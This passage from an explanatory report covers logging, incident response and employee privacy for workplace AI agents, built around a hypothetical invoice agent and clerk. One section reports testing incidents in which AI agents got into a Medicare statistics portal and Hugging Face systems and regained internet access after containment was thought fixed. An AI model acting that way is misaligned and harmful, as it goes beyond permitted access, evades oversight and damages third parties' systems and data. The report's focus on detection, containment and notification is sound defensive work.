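When somebody else's agent breaks into a company, existing guidance on intrusions covers much of the response. The Mitiga executive also recommends reporting the break-in as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The criticism applies more strongly to companies like the wholesaler, which run agents but didn't build the models. They have to adapt advice meant for developers until NIST finishes revising its general incident guidance.

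### Three incidents from AI testing

The best-documented recent incidents all arose from work by AI developers or evaluators, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and not from ordinary office use. So they don't show how often workplace agents go wrong, but they are useful evidence of how long people took to notice an agent's actions and respond.

| | Services Australia | Hugging Face | UK AI Security Institute |
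|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 10 July | 25 July |
| First known to notice | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Hugging Face | The institute |
| Time until then | Up to 54 days | At most 6 days | 3 days |
| Time until the other side knew | 83 days | About 10 days | 9 days |
| Main missing control | Live monitoring of the agent, and detection at the portal | Effective isolation, tested before the restart | Clear limits on internet use |

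An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files in the statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, based on documents tabled in parliament, that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't email the agency until 10 September. The email said that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

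The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later during a daily check and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

About two thirds of the 83-day delay passed before OpenAI noticed the breach, and the rest came afterwards. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying people, but now thought it better to notify them with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might not have been discovered without the email. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the government is investigating why its own systems missed the access,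 among other questions. The portal was an old system, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during tests. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this monitoring allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

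Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the intrusion to agents in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents compromised parts of both companies' systems and obtained limited private data from Hugging Face.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route and rebuilt the affected service. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had regained internet access. The repair fixed the known faults but did not establish whether the agents were isolated. Of the three cases, this is the strongest evidence for testing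 containment before a restart.

OpenAI later quarantined the main model's weights and delayed some training. It also brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of their review, which covered roughly one week and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Their findings are valuable, but they are not an independent account of the whole incident.

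**The UK AI Security Institute**, a government body that tests AI models, contained its incident much faster. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model caused two of the 19 unauthorized events, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the tests began. Staff stopped the related tests and isolated the machines within roughly an hour of the detection. The institute told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August.

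The institute had deliberately allowed the agents internet access but had not explicitly told them how they could use it, which it considers a possible contributing cause of the unauthorized activity. Eurasia Review reports such activity in 10 of 122 test runs, with no resulting harm. The tests were designed to measure the models' full abilities, so that rate doesn't apply to products in normal use.

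### Records on both sides

The operator of an agent and the owner of the system it reached hold different parts of the evidence. OpenAI's records made it possible to find the Medicare access, which the government had not noticed. Hugging Face, by contrast, announced the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the source. It also recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

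Neither the operator nor the affected organisation can safely rely on the other to notice an incident. The same commentary says that two organisations reached by Anthropic's models had not detected the activity before Anthropic told them. The operator may also take months to find an incident in its own records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

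A late warning is useful only if the organisation that receives it still has its logs. If Services Australia had kept its logs for 90 days, a period the Mitiga executive calls typical, the entries recording the access would have expired on 17 September, two days after staff confirmed the weakness.

The operator has to know which runs to search. The SC Media commentary argues that customers who buy AI security tests should be able to find out months later whether a faulty configuration affected their runs. The wholesaler needs the same right if a vendor hosts its agent, and the vendor can provide this information only if it recorded the configuration of each run.

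The federal practices recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with the affected party's investigators. A useful notice would give the exact times, the accounts and network addresses the agent used, and the changes it made, so the recipient could check its own logs for matching entries. If the recipient finds changes that the notice doesn't mention, either the operator's record is incomplete or something else was using the same access.

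## Employee privacy and legal duties

The records that help a company investigate its AI systems also contain information about the people who use those systems. A complete log of an AI tool shows what employees asked, what they drafted and sometimes what worried them. It also contains confidential text, which makes it a target for theft. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that audit records like the ones they propose contain a lot of information about users and their intentions.

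### What the invoice log reveals about the clerk

| Part of the record | What it may reveal about Barrow |
|---|---|
| `on_behalf_of` with the time | When Barrow starts work, takes breaks and goes home |
| Time from draft to approval | How quickly Barrow appears to work |
| Approvals and refusals | How often Barrow disagrees with the agent or makes a mistake |
| Network address, if logged | Whether Barrow is working from home |
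| Text of the request | Anything Barrow typed |
| Trace ID | Barrow's activity in every system the agent used |

The text employees type is the most sensitive part of the log. If an employee types "please hurry, I have to be at the hospital by eleven", the log contains health information, which data protection law treats more strictly than most other data.

Managers can easily misread approval times. Barrow approved the £4,180 draft after 17 minutes, and may have spent that time checking the invoice, serving a customer or drinking coffee. If managers ranked clerks by approval speed, the clerks would probably approve faster, which would weaken the wholesaler's check on payments.

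The easiest way to protect employees' privacy is to collect less data. Barrow makes the same request every morning, so a button marked "Process overnight invoices" could replace the text box, and the log would still record the request. This doesn't work for a chat assistant, because users need to type their own questions.

### The EU AI Act's rules on logs

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system at work.

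| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(7) | Deployer that is an employer | Tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using the system at work |

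The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires logging only for events that help identify risks and substantial changes, and events that the provider and deployer need for their own monitoring. It lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and these include the people who verified a match. For other high-risk systems, the article mentions neither prompts nor users' names.

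Six months is a minimum, and the right period depends on the system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, other laws, particularly data protection law, can override this minimum. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. A private company's system that is already in use on the start date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the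 underlying language model might be such a change.

The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that separate guidelines on providers' and deployers' duties are still to come. Until then, companies have little official guidance on how detailed a log must be.

### Why most office assistants fall outside

The best official guide to what counts as high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The consultation on it ran until 23 June, so details may change. The draft describes the Act's list of high-risk uses as exhaustive. For employment, these uses are:

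- recruiting or selecting people
- making decisions about working conditions, promotion or dismissal
- allocating tasks according to a worker's behaviour or personal traits
- monitoring or evaluating workers' performance and behaviour

The list does not include searching the staff handbook, drafting emails or preparing supplier payments, so most office assistants are not high-risk, and neither is the invoice agent. The Act still requires companies to support AI literacy among the staff who use them.

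Whether a system is high-risk depends more on its purpose than on its technology. One of the Commission's high-risk examples is a scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and declined shifts, then gives the best shifts to the highest-ranked workers. A system that tracks parcels and reports possible mistakes only to the employee in charge is not high-risk. A high-risk system is still high-risk if a human approves its results.

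An AI monitor that reads the invoice agent's records is harder to classify. The draft excludes systems that a company uses only to meet legal duties or protect its assets, provided it doesn't also use them to judge staff. But the draft also gives "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating behaviour. A tool that scores each clerk's likelihood of committing fraud seems to fit both passages. The wholesaler can largely avoid the problem by having the monitor score the agent's runs instead of the clerks, and by keeping its alarms out of staff appraisals.

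A company can also make an ordinary assistant high-risk by changing its use, for example by setting up the chat assistant to rank clerks by their approval records. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can become its provider and take on a provider's heavier duties. The amended article in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the original vendor to help the new provider, unless the vendor has clearly ruled out such a change.

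### What data protection law requires

Data protection law applies to almost any log that identifies an employee, whether or not the AI system is high-risk. The AI Act leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes proposed changes to the GDPR as still under negotiation. Britain has its own version of the GDPR with the same basic principles.

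Purpose limitation means a company must collect personal data for stated purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. If the wholesaler tells its clerks that the log is for investigating payment errors, it can't simply start using the log for pay reviews. An AI system that did the reviews could also count as high-risk under the AI Act, so the company could face legal problems under both that Act and data protection law.

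Data minimisation means collecting only the data the purpose requires, and storage limitation means keeping it no longer than necessary. The GDPR doesn't set a specific retention period, so the company has to choose one and be able to justify it.

An employer needs a legal basis for the logging. Employers usually rely on their legitimate interest in security, which they must weigh against the effect on staff. Consent is a poor basis because an employee can rarely refuse freely.

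Staff must know about monitoring in advance. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's personal messages on a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had not properly protected his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether he knew the extent of the monitoring beforehand. A general line in the staff handbook such as "we may monitor IT systems" is therefore a weak defence for storing every prompt.

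If monitoring is likely to create a high risk for people, the company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts. European regulators' guidance lists nine warning signs and treats two as usually enough. Systematic monitoring of employees shows two, because the guidance counts employees as vulnerable in relation to their employer. For the invoice agent, the assessment would go roughly as follows:

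1. Describe the log, its purpose and who can read it.
2. Ask whether a less intrusive record would do, such as a button press in place of typed text.
3. List the risks to the clerks, for example unfair appraisals or a leak of health information.
4. Choose safeguards and record the risk that remains. If it is still high, consult the regulator before starting.

An employee can also request a copy of their personal data, which the company must normally provide within a month. Barrow's copy would probably include the typed requests and the log entries that name Barrow. The company may have to remove other people's information first, which takes much longer with free text than with structured fields.

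### Works councils

In some countries, employees also have a collective say in monitoring. Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer whose employees have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance. German courts read this broadly to cover any technology that could be used for such monitoring. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

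An employer let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser, and its works council asked the Hamburg labour court to stop this. In January 2024 the court rejected the application, largely because the employer couldn't see what staff did in those accounts. A company account with logs that managers can search would very likely have needed the council's agreement.

The arrangement that the works council could not block also left the employer with no audit record. An employer that leaves staff on private accounts to avoid a negotiation would have no evidence if something went wrong. It seems better to negotiate an agreement that lists the logged fields, names who may read them and forbids their use in appraisals.

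### Conversation logs in court

Courts can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer chats, including ones that users had deleted, and API data from business customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

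These customers were not parties to the case. If a company's agent used an ordinary API account and the company had promised staff that the provider would delete their text within 30 days, that promise would have been wrong for several months. Zero retention is worth having where it is available, because a provider can't preserve or hand over text it never stored.

In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, including its own logs, and its opponent can demand that evidence. Routine deletion before that point is normally lawful. The company should therefore adopt a deletion schedule before there is a dispute, and have a way to suspend deletion for particular records.

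### Ways to keep evidence and protect staff

| Method | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Codes in place of names, with the list kept separately | Casual browsing by people who read logs | Colleagues may recognise the only clerk on duty |
| Encrypted text that two people must open together | One curious or dishonest administrator | Two people can collude, or lose their keys |
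| Short retention of text and longer retention of metadata | Theft or misuse of old conversations | Some incidents surface after the text has gone |
| A log of who opens the text | Unjustified reading | Works only if somebody checks it |

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several refinements of the first method. A company can use a different identifier for each outside service, so that the services can't combine their records of one person, or encrypt the identifiers so that only the auditor can read them. When a request leaves the company, it can also replace the chain of names with a meaningless code. A supplier's system would then receive neither Barrow's name nor the names of the agents that took part.

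For the second method, the wholesaler could divide the encryption key among three people so that any two can recover it. Suppose the key is the number 7. The software picks a random slope, here 5, and calculates points on the line

f(x) = 7 + 5x,

which gives shares of 12, 17 and 22. The first two holders can recover the key as 2 × 12 − 17 = 7, and any other pair can also work out the line. One share isn't enough because many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing at all. If one person leaves or loses a share, the other two can still open the text.

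The key holders might be the finance manager, the person responsible for data protection and an employee representative. The two managers could still open a conversation without the representative, so the representative should receive the log of who opened what. Automatic checks don't need the key, because account numbers and amounts can stay in unencrypted fields and an AI monitor can read a request as it arrives, before the software encrypts it for storage.

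The log of readers also has a legal use. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask when and why somebody consulted their data. They are not generally entitled to the names of the staff involved, unless they need those names to exercise their rights. An employee in Barrow's position at a German depot could therefore ask whether anyone had read the conversations, and the employer would need a log to answer.

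### How much to keep

The strongest argument for keeping full records is that nobody knows in advance which sentence will matter, and investigators can't recover text that the company has deleted. Full records can also protect employees. If the wholesaler accuses Barrow of requesting a fraudulent payment, the original text may be Barrow's best defence. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace an agent's important actions to a person and contest them afterwards, but they find few documented deployments where people can reliably do both.

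Every stored conversation can be stolen, demanded in court or used for a purpose that nobody mentioned when it was collected. Suppose 200 employees each have ten conversations with a chat assistant per working day. Most of these conversations would never help an investigation, but a thief who copied a year of them would get 500,000, compared with about 42,000 if the company deleted them after 30 days.

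Monitoring may also change how people use AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), David Almog hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. Workers followed the recommendations less often when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, and their results got worse. The evaluator influenced the worker's next contract, so a security log that managers can't open may have a much smaller effect.

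*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) combined 94 samples and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but found that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive. There is little direct evidence on whether logging employees' AI prompts drives them to private accounts, but it is plausible. If it does, the company could end up with a worse record of AI use than if it had logged less.

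The balance depends on what the AI system can do. Keeping full text for a year is still reasonable for the invoice agent. For a chat assistant that can't change anything, it would probably be enough to keep text for 30 to 90 days and metadata, including which files it opened, for a year.

### A retention schedule for the invoice agent

This schedule assumes that the wholesaler is a British company.

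| Record | Kept for | Who can open it | Legal duty or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and payment entries | Six years from the end of the financial year | Finance team | Duty under tax rules |
| Audit records, with a code for the clerk | Two years | Security staff and auditors | Choice |
| List matching codes to clerks | Two years | Data protection lead | Choice |
| Full text of each run, encrypted | One year | Any two of the three key holders | Choice |
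| Log of who opened the text | Two years | Internal auditor and employee representative | Choice |
| Records relevant to an expected lawsuit | Until the case ends | Lawyers and investigators | Duty |

The law still limits the retention periods marked as choices. The wholesaler must be able to explain why it needs each period, and must delete the records when the need ends. It must also tell the clerks about the log, keep the log secure and answer access requests. The split key and the button are optional, but they would help to show that the wholesaler took data minimisation seriously.

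Keeping text for one year allows more than the four months that Google took to confirm the break-in by its Gemini model. Keeping audit records for two years lets an auditor compare one year with the previous one. Neither the AI Act's six-month minimum nor the card industry's one-year rule applies to this agent.

The codes protect Barrow only partly. The accounting system will probably store the approver's name with each payment for the full six years, so anyone who can open both that system and the coded records can match the times and work out whose code it is. The wholesaler should limit who has access to both.

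Deletion also has to cover the backups. If the software uses a new encryption key each month, the wholesaler can destroy all the shares of a key once the text it encrypts is a year old, which makes every copy unreadable. An auditor can test this by choosing a run from 14 months ago. The audit record should still exist, but nobody should be able to open the text.
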